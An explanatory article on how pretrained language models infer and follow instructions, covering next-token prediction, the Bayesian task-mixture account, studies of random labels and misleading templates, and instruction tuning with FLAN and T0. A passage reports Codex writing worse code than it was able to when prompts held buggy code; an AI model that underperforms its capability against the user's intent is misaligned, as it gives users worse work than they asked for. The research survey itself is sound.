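# Instruction following in pretrained language models and its relation to broad pretraining

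## From single-task models to broad pretraining

A language model is a statistical model of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, and people use them by typing a prompt, which may be a question, a request, or a document with a remark attached. Instruction following means doing the task described in a prompt, under the conditions given there. For most of the history of language processing, models didn't have to do this because each had only one task. The need arose when researchers turned to broad pretraining, in which a single model learns from varied text that contains many tasks not labelled as such.

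### Predicting the next token

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over strings, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) define it in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. The strings consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since text has an order, the probability of a text $x$ made up of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ breaks up into a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

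Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. A model that computes these probabilities can also generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and appending it.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that real text becomes more probable. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

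The actual next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Pretraining lowers the average over a very large corpus, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often counting the loss only on the part of each example that the model should produce.

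The pretraining objective doesn't refer to a user. It trains the model to predict text, whether a request is followed by an answer or by five more requests. In their survey *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe this as a mismatch between the training objective and what users want, and count it among the major problems of large language models.

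### One model for each task

Until about 2019, researchers usually trained a separate model for each text task. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, for example, a researcher collected a few thousand labelled reviews and trained a model to reproduce the labels. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the widely used model of the same name, describes a more efficient method of pretraining a model once on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning a fresh copy of its parameters for each task, so each task still ends up with its own model.

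Such a model needs no instruction because its training data already determine the task. It estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, which has no term for the task. If the review classifier is given a French poem and a request to translate it, it will still return "positive" or "negative", because classifying sentiment is the only task it can perform. Its errors are therefore wrong labels rather than wrong choices of task.

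Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this practice typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. A dataset that large is hard to collect for some useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story. They also worried that a large model tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark scores exaggerate its real skill.

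### Moving the task into the text

An early attempt at a general model still used labelled data but presented each task as a question. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, trained one network on ten tasks, including translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and turning questions into database queries. Every example consisted of a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the context was an English sentence and the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" The network had no task-specific parts, so it had to identify the task from the question and any clues in the context.

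Joint training improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others. The best joint model scored 13.7 on translation, measured by overlap with reference translations, compared with 25.5 for the same network trained on that task alone. On extracting kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, the joint model scored 34.7 and the single-task model 15.6. McCann and colleagues leave the total score for the ten separate models blank, explaining that it is not well defined "without a mechanism for choosing between models". A person chose which separate model to use, but the joint network had to identify the task from the question, so the researchers checked a sample of its answers for mix-ups. They found none. German words appeared only in translations, and answers to sentiment questions were always "positive" or "negative".

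But ten tasks is a small number for a model to learn from. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that for a model learning to handle tasks in general, each dataset is in effect a single training example, and machine learning usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples. Making that many datasets by hand looked very difficult, so they went without labelled tasks and relied on web text, in which people perform tasks in passing. For example, someone quotes a French phrase and then gives the English, and a model has to predict the translation to predict the page well. Their corpus, WebText, held about 8 million documents, which they gathered by following links that Reddit users had rated well.

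They also argued that plain prediction might be enough. A translation example can be written as one sequence containing the words "translate to french", an English text, and the French text. Supervised training scores the model only on the French part, while language modelling scores it on the whole sequence. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible therefore also predicts the French part as well as possible. This argument doesn't cover training speed, and in preliminary experiments learning was much slower than with explicit supervision. Web text also isn't formatted this neatly.

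The resulting model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. Radford and colleagues wrote that a general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and GPT-2 received the task as a cue in the text. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. To get a translation, they wrote several pairs in the form *English sentence = French sentence* and left the last pair unfinished. The summaries were poor, averaging 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article. But without "TL;DR:" the score dropped to 15.0, so the cue made a large difference even though the model had very little skill at summarizing.

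Later in 2019, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues put every task into the same text-to-text format for their model T5, which had learned in pretraining to restore missing stretches of text (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). Each input began with a short prefix identifying the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learned to output "Das ist gut." For classification, it learned to write out the label as a word. Because T5 could in principle write anything, it might have answered "hamburger" when the valid labels were words like "entailment" and "neutral". The researchers would have counted such an answer as wrong, but they never saw one.

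Raffel and colleagues also found that the exact wording of the prefix mattered little. This is not very surprising, because in their standard set-up (a later section covers their experiments with mixtures of tasks) they fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 for each task. In a copy fine-tuned only on translation, the parameters determine the task as firmly as they do in BERT, so the prefix is more like a label than an instruction.

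GPT-3 did not need a separate copy of the model for each task. Brown and colleagues trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, then tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its parameters. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt held only a written description of the task. In the one-shot setting, it also held one worked example. In the few-shot setting, it typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once.

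One of their tests, LAMBADA, shows how much accuracy can depend on conveying the task. The model has to supply the missing last word of a passage. An ordinary language model has no information that the passage ends there, so it spreads probability over words that would continue the sentence. These predictions are reasonable but count as errors. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. The parameters were the same in both runs, so at least part of the shortfall had come from the model not identifying the task. However, accuracy fell to 72.5% with only one solved example, and the few-shot format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the series by almost 20 points.

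### Competence, instruction following and intent

Once one model can do many tasks, every prompt has to convey which task it calls for, and the model can make a new kind of error by giving a good answer to a different task. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) uses the example of a prompt that asks for a person's name. It counts replying with a profession as answering a different task, and replying with the wrong name as failing to carry out the right one. A single score for right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish between these errors.

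Competence is the ability to do a task, instruction following is doing the task the prompt asks for, and serving the user's intent is doing what the person wanted, including what the wording left out. Suppose a landlord pastes in a tenant's letter, written in French, and types "Summarise this in one English sentence, I have to answer it today." A fluent English translation of the whole letter shows competence in French but ignores the instruction. "The tenant is unhappy with the heating" follows the instruction, but if the letter also threatens to withhold rent from Friday, that summary doesn't give the landlord what he needs.

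*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives a testable definition of "intent misaligned". A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of A and can tell apart the situations that call for each. It counts as capable of a task if, for example, a better prompt or a comparatively small amount of fine-tuning can get it to do the task. Codex fitted this definition in one respect, because it wrote worse code than it was able to when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs. The gap grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

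That definition is based on what the user would prefer, so it does not distinguish failing to follow an instruction from failing to meet an unstated wish. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates explicit intentions, which cover following instructions, from implicit ones, such as staying truthful, which users rarely ask for.

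There is decent evidence that competence and instruction following are different abilities. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, a version fine-tuned on conversations. The base models scored competitively on conventional benchmarks, but their answers to open questions were often not the ones people preferred. Asked for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B listed "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, draw the same distinction from small models that give the correct answer when told to give an incorrect one.

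The gap also appears in more recent models that work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) scores reaching the goal separately from following the instructions along the way. Goal scores were clustered near the top, which the paper attributes partly to test tasks that were too easy. Instruction-following scores still varied widely, with several models about 20 to 30 points below the strongest.

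### Three ways of measuring

The oldest of the three common measures is human preference, in which people read two or more responses and choose the one they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues made it their main metric, and also had labellers mark whether each response attempted the wrong task and whether it met the stated constraints. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written the prompts, so they had to judge responses by their own reading of someone else's intent.

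Human judges are slow and expensive, so much of the field now uses a language model instead. The judge is given a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response, and 50% means the two models are equal. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when they gave GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, its verdict was consistent in only 65% of cases, which is why careful studies run each comparison twice with the order swapped. They also tested for bias towards longer answers by padding answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. Two weaker judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that this length bias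 still varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one judge may not suit another.

A program can check some instructions without any judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built from 25 types of such instruction, including minimum word counts, required keywords, a ban on commas and output in a given format. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of them. GPT-4 satisfied 84% of the individual instructions but only 77% of the prompts in full, since missing one instruction fails the whole prompt. A simple text match can wrongly fail a response, for example when the required closing phrase is in bold type, so Zhou and colleagues also report a looser score that strips formatting and opening or closing pleasantries. The test is narrow because a program cannot tell whether a response is funny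 or answers the question, and a nonsensical essay of the right length would pass. Most tests of this kind are in English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes in introducing one in Chinese and English.

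## How a pretrained model guesses which task a prompt calls for

A base model receives a prompt as the opening of some text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Nothing in the prompt marks it as a user's request, so the model's continuation depends on what sort of text the prompt resembles. In continuing the text, the model implicitly guesses the task, a process called task inference.

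### The prompt as evidence

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a possible continuation and $t$ a task. "Task" has a broad meaning here. It covers any regular way of carrying a text on, such as answering a question, translating a line or adding another item to a list. The probability of a continuation is then a mixture over tasks:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

The task weight $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt $x$ belongs to task $t$. The other factor, $p(y \mid x, t)$, is the probability that a text of that kind would continue with $y$. By Bayes' rule, the task weight is proportional to $p(t)\,p(x \mid t)$, which is how common the task is in the training text multiplied by how likely that task is to produce this prompt. The weights change as the model writes because each new token is added to the prompt.

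The formula describes behaviour and doesn't identify a procedure inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the inference "amortized". On this view, the network learns a computationally demanding inference rule once, during pretraining, and then reuses it on each prompt without explicitly running Bayes' rule.

### The moon landing

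A well-known example comes from *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

This is a sensible continuation of the text. The original sentence could easily appear on a page of writing exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. On other web pages, someone makes such a request and gets an explanation underneath, but nothing in the prompt indicates that it comes from one of those. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, contrasted predicting the next word with "safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

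Some numbers help to show how the mixture produces this result. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of page | Share of training text | Relative chance of containing the request | Task weight | Task weight if the prompt ends in "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of exercises | 2% | 30 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Request with a reply | 10% | 3 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Anything else | 88% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

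Pages with replies are five times as common as lists of exercises, but a list is ten times as likely to contain this sentence, so it ends up with twice the weight. Now suppose another request comes next on 90% of the lists, 5% of the pages with replies and 10% of the rest. The mixture gives

$$0.61 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.09 \times 0.1 \approx 0.57$$

for another request. If an explanation comes next on 2%, 90% and 20% of these pages, its probability is only about 0.30. The model may be perfectly able to explain the moon landing and still be more likely to write a new request. Once it has done so, the new request is evidence too, and the weight on the list rises to about 0.96. That may be why GPT-3 went on to write four of them.

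A small change of format can reverse this. Suppose the user puts "Question:" before the request and "Answer:" after it. If "Answer:" follows such a request on 30% of pages with replies but only 1% of other pages, the weights become those in the last column, and the probability of an explanation rises to about 0.84, even if nothing else changes. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives a similar example: a base model given a question about the capital of France followed by "Answer:" continues with "Paris". He notes that without a clear format, a base model may repeat the question, add a second one or write both sides of a conversation.

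Worked examples shift the odds further. In the invented numbers, the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of the list. If a request followed by its explanation is 20 times as likely to appear on a page with replies as on a list, one such example makes the odds 10 to 1 in favour of a reply, and two make them 200 to 1. Few-shot prompting can therefore specify a task without teaching the model how to do it.

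OpenAI chose the moon-landing sample to illustrate its announcement, so the sample doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed this way. People still preferred InstructGPT when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prefix meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode", so prompt format was only part of the problem.

### The Bayesian account

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with a more formal version of the idea that a model infers a hidden task from examples in its prompt. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. Their paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish",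 although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples.

Xie and colleagues traced this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, so recognising a biography helps a model to predict the rest of it. They proved that the same skill can carry over to prompts, under several assumptions:

- Each pretraining document has one hidden concept, written $\theta$, which governs how the text moves from token to token. Formally, the document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that passes through unseen states and emits a token at each.
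- The language model has learned the distribution of these documents exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt, $\theta^*$, is among those in the pretraining data.
- Separators between examples, such as line breaks, are not much more likely under one concept than under another.

The main difficulty in the proof is that prompts are strange documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is improbable text even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues compared how well each rival concept explains the whole prompt. After $n$ examples, the weight of a rival relative to the right concept is

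$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\, e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unusual transitions between examples remove, $r_n$ settles at a negative value and the rival concept's weight shrinks exponentially. With enough examples, the model's error falls to the lowest possible level. Longer examples also help, because the inputs provide evidence about the concept even apart from their outputs.

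To test this, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data. Like GPT-3, the small models were sensitive to the order of examples, and reordering the same four changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In one setting, they also did worse with a few examples than with none, as GPT-3 had with a single example on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layout of the prompt is a distraction at first.

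The result shows that ordinary prediction can produce task inference, but not that GPT-3 works this way, because real web text doesn't come from five hidden Markov models and no real model fits its training data exactly. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) later extends this approach to instructions. It models an instruction as text that the hidden task generates, so the instruction is evidence about the task, just as an example is.

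### What the examples in a prompt convey

If examples mainly identify a task the model already knows, errors in them should do limited damage. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples per prompt. The six models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and each answered in two ways, by predicting the label from the text and by finding the label that made the text most probable.

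Random labels in the prompt's examples lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes to the examples had larger effects. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label, but had little effect when it scored the text. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as poorly as with no examples, or worse.

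In terms of the mixture, randomly labelled reviews are still good evidence that the task is to sort reviews into positive and negative, which the model learned to do in pretraining. Min and colleagues related their finding to an earlier idea that examples serve for "task location", and they expected instructions to work in much the same way. They also concluded that in-context learning may fail on a task if the model hasn't already learned the link between input and output in pretraining.

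The effect of wrong labels varied widely between datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 classification datasets and measured how accuracy changed with the share of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The datasets where labels hardly mattered tended to be ones where the model did little better than guessing, so some of the apparent robustness was just poor performance. Min and colleagues had also found one case with a drop of nearly 14 points.

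Random labels clearly hurt performance on almost all datasets when the examples closely resemble the item to classify, according to *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023).

Reversed labels, unlike random ones, consistently describe another task, such as labeling every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with all labels flipped, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the examples would score far below 50%. The small models barely changed their answers, but text-davinci-002, a large model in the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. Large models also performed well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have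 no connection with the task.

In these tests, fine-tuning on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning the meaning of "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. With flipped labels, the tuned models' accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, while one untuned model's fell to 31%. This fits a mixture of possible tasks in which tuning has put more weight on the usual one.

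More recent work is consistent with both findings. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that models that process audio still picked up the right output format from examples with shuffled labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), reviewing the text studies, concludes that random labels sometimes have little effect, but that models can also learn new mappings from examples and lose accuracy when the labels are wrong. Examples therefore help models identify a familiar task, and large enough models can also learn a new rule from them.

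### What the wording of an instruction conveys

Instructions can be tested in a similar way, by replacing them with something useless or wrong. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It used over 30 templates in five categories. Instructive templates asked something like "Are we justified in saying that...?" Moderately misleading templates asked for a related task, such as judging a paraphrase, and extremely misleading ones asked for an unrelated task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, for example one about boiling bonito flakes for stock. Null templates added no words.

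Models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, on every dataset and at every size. They did much worse with null templates. Misleading templates had no consistent effect, though each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading template than with proper instructions. The answer words mattered more than the template. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples. Another model learned faster from an irrelevant question with yes/no answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as the answers.

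These results are weaker evidence about prompts than they first appear. In most of the few-shot tests, Webson and Pavlick updated the models' parameters on 4 to 256 examples, so training could establish the task regardless of the template's wording, as it did for T5 and its prefixes. The exception was GPT-3, which received 16 examples in the prompt and no updates. It also performed about equally well with every template category except null, but 16 solved examples alone are strong evidence about the task. With no examples, GPT-3 and the other models without instruction tuning scored only slightly above chance, so the comparison reveals little about how they interpret instructions.

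T0++ had already been fine-tuned on many tasks described in words. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 78% on natural language inference when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. But T0++ was also the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between proper instructions and every other category of template, so it wasn't ignoring the wording altogether.

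*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) found that people can do well with irrelevant instructions, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. Given two sentences separated by a complaint about inflections in Middle English, people gave the correct answer for an inference task 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Two sentences with a yes/no choice apparently suggest inference to people as well, which makes the models' success with irrelevant prompts look reasonable.

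People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. To test these, Webson and colleagues picked sentence pairs on which the stated task and inference had opposite answers. People mostly did the stated task. T0++ and another instruction-tuned model, Flan-T5, tended to keep judging inference, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. On one prompt that asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it judged inference every time, while people judged the meaning. Ignoring a remark about grammar is easy to justify because it is weak evidence for any task, but a direct question about meaning ought to greatly change a model's guess about which task is intended.

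### Bugs in the prompt

The hidden variable in the mixture can include a text's quality as well as its purpose. Codex learned from public code on GitHub, where both careful and careless programmers post their work. If a file already contains several mistakes, a careless programmer probably wrote it, and the next function is likely to contain mistakes too. That would explain the result mentioned earlier from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, in which subtle bugs in the prompt led Codex to write worse code than it could.

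The researchers used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, that would often run without an error message but give a wrong answer. They then put three other problems before each test problem, with either correct or buggy solutions, and compared the results with those from prompts without solved problems. In some prompts, they added a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

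The comment helped only a little. Codex also wrote worse code when the prompt contained no solved problems than when it contained correct ones. We would expect this if the model assigns some probability to a careless author when given only the problem, and correct examples remove that probability.

The researchers also considered whether Codex performed worse simply because the buggy code was unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub has plenty of code with such bugs. Their argument that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code is weaker, because they assumed, but didn't test, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the comment. Since the training data mixes good and bad code, one remedy they propose is to label the code by quality and then put the "high quality" label in the prompt.

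### Why better prediction need not help

A model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily do what users want, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of continuations. If 57% of the texts that contain the request to explain the moon landing continue with another request, a perfect predictor gives another request a probability of 57%. Improving the model's knowledge of the moon landing makes its explanations better when it gives one, but doesn't change how likely it is to give an explanation rather than another request.

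The model lacks information about the user's situation. Someone who types a sentence into a box and waits almost certainly wants a reply, but a web corpus contains little evidence of that situation. The user can supply the information through the format of the prompt, and developers can supply it through further training, which can be described as a shift in the weights the model gives to different tasks.

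The Codex result is direct evidence on this point, because the gap in quality between code written after good examples and code written after buggy ones grew with model size. A larger model is presumably better at detecting that the earlier code is poor, and so better at matching it. Ouyang and colleagues likewise start by observing that making a language model bigger doesn't inherently make it better at following a user's intent.

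Scale does help when the prompt contains clear evidence of the task, as the flipped-label tests showed. Even then, a model's loss doesn't fully predict how well it will use that evidence. In one of the artificial tests by Xie and colleagues, models with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text (1.33), but the larger one used the examples in its prompt slightly better, scoring 85% against 81%.

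### What the mixture leaves unexplained

The formula is appealing partly because it can hardly be wrong. The sum is just a rule of probability and holds for any set of tasks, so someone who picks the tasks after seeing the output can explain almost anything. If a model ignores an instruction, for example, they can say that the usual task had a high weight. The account makes testable predictions only when the tasks and their frequencies are fixed in advance, as they were in the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues.

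One prediction of the Bayesian account can be tested without knowing the tasks. Suppose a Bayesian learner treats the examples in a prompt like repeated coin flips, whose order carries no information. Its prediction for the next flip should match its prediction for a much later one, averaged over what might come between, because imagining the missing flips adds no knowledge. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this "martingale property" by having models generate the missing data themselves. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short stretches of generated data but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

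Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do rule out a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as interchangeable. But it makes sense for a model of ordinary text to treat order as informative, and the tests used simple synthetic data, so looser versions of the Bayesian account remain possible. Under those versions, the task weights are best treated as an approximation, not as the model's exact degrees of confidence.

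New tasks are a harder problem because Bayes' rule can't give weight to a task that had none before the prompt. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) sets out to relax several assumptions, including the one that the task already has some weight. In its analysis of instructions with no counterpart in pretraining, the model converges on the right task only if the evidence from examples grows faster than the disturbance that the unfamiliar instruction causes.

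Measurements of models' internal states suggest a similar divide between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examined 12 pretrained models on simple tasks that map one word to another. As the models saw more examples of a familiar task, their internal states moved towards a point characteristic of that task, much as the mixture account would predict. With unfamiliar tasks, the states lay almost entirely outside the region spanned by those for familiar tasks, so no weighted combination of familiar tasks describes what the models were doing.

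## Fine-tuning on many tasks described in words

To get an answer from a base model, a user has to write a prompt that looks like text in which an answer comes next. In 2021, several research groups tried to make this unnecessary by training models further on plain instructions with suitable responses, a method called instruction tuning. They made the training data from existing labelled datasets for translation, sentiment analysis and other standard tasks. A model fine-tuned on fifty tasks might get better only at those fifty, so the groups tested their models on kinds of task that they had kept out of training.

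### Turning datasets into instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 public datasets to develop Google's model FLAN. A template is text with gaps that a program fills from an item in the dataset. The item's label becomes the response.

One of their items comes from natural language inference. Its passage reports that the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov spent a record 438 days in space in 1994 and 1995. The model has to decide whether a second sentence, about Russians holding the record, follows from it. Two of the templates that Wei and colleagues show for this item give roughly these training examples:

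| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | *[passage]* Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space? Options: yes, no | Read the following and determine if the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise: *[passage]* Hypothesis: Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space. Options: yes, no |
| Response | yes | yes |

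Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment. In classification tasks, the list of options at the end shows the model which word to use for each answer. Without the list, the model may spread the probability of a positive answer over "yes", "correct", "that's right" and so on.

### The loss

Each training example has an instruction $u$, which includes the item's own text, and a response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, except that the sum covers only the response:

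$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The model predicts each token of the response with the instruction as part of its input, but the training loss is computed only on the response. Webson, Raffel and colleagues trained T0 this way at about the same time as FLAN was built (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021).

The loss can fall for two quite different reasons. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 in the example above, because it gives only 0.4 to the two permitted answers together and is undecided between them. The loss on this one-token response then splits into two parts:

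$$-\log 0.2 = \underbrace{-\log 0.4}_{\text{giving a permitted answer}} \; \underbrace{-\log 0.5}_{\text{choosing the right one}} \approx 0.92 + 0.69$$

Training can remove the first part by teaching the model to reply with one of the options, even if it learns nothing about inference and still guesses. One objection to this line of work, described below, is that much of the measured gain may come from learning to reply this way.

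Because the datasets differ greatly in size, FLAN sampled each one with a weight proportional to $\min(N_d, 3000)$, where $N_d$ is its number of examples. A dataset of 300 examples therefore got a tenth of the weight of one with 3,000 or 3 million. Fine-tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

### What counts as a new task

Before FLAN and T0 appeared in 2021, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, had collected the instructions that dataset creators wrote for paid crowdworkers. They split these into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or a plausible wrong answer, and called the result Natural Instructions. Its successor, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), had 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 people. Wang, Mishra and colleagues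 used these tasks to train a series of models called Tk-Instruct. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) merged the data behind FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions with some reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks.

| Collection | Training tasks | Main model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 49 in the main test | BART, 140 million parameters | 12 other tasks, or a whole category |
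| FLAN | up to 62 datasets | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion | One cluster of datasets at a time |
| T0 | 39 datasets | T5, 11 billion | Four types of task |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 757 in English | T5, up to 11 billion | 119 English tasks from held-out categories |
| Flan Collection | 1,836 | T5, mostly 3 billion | Two benchmarks of mixed difficult questions |

These projects differ in how strictly they define a new task. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data included nothing from its cluster. When they tested natural language inference, they also left out the paraphrase cluster, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task. They therefore had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested. The T0 project trained a single model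 and held out natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word.

The results of Mishra and colleagues suggest that a model's score on unseen tasks depends a lot on how similar those tasks are to the ones in its training data. Their model scored 46 on new question-writing tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, when it had been trained on other question-writing tasks. When they removed that category from training, the score was 17. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of test tasks.

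### Gains on held-out tasks

The most informative comparison for FLAN is with LaMDA-PT, the base model it started from. LaMDA-PT received the prompts designed for GPT-3, because plain instructions don't suit a base model. Its scores with a few worked examples in the prompt are also included here. FLAN received only an instruction, and its scores are averages over several wordings of that instruction.

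| Held-out test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| English to Romanian translation | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Inference, a hard dataset (chance is 33.3) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

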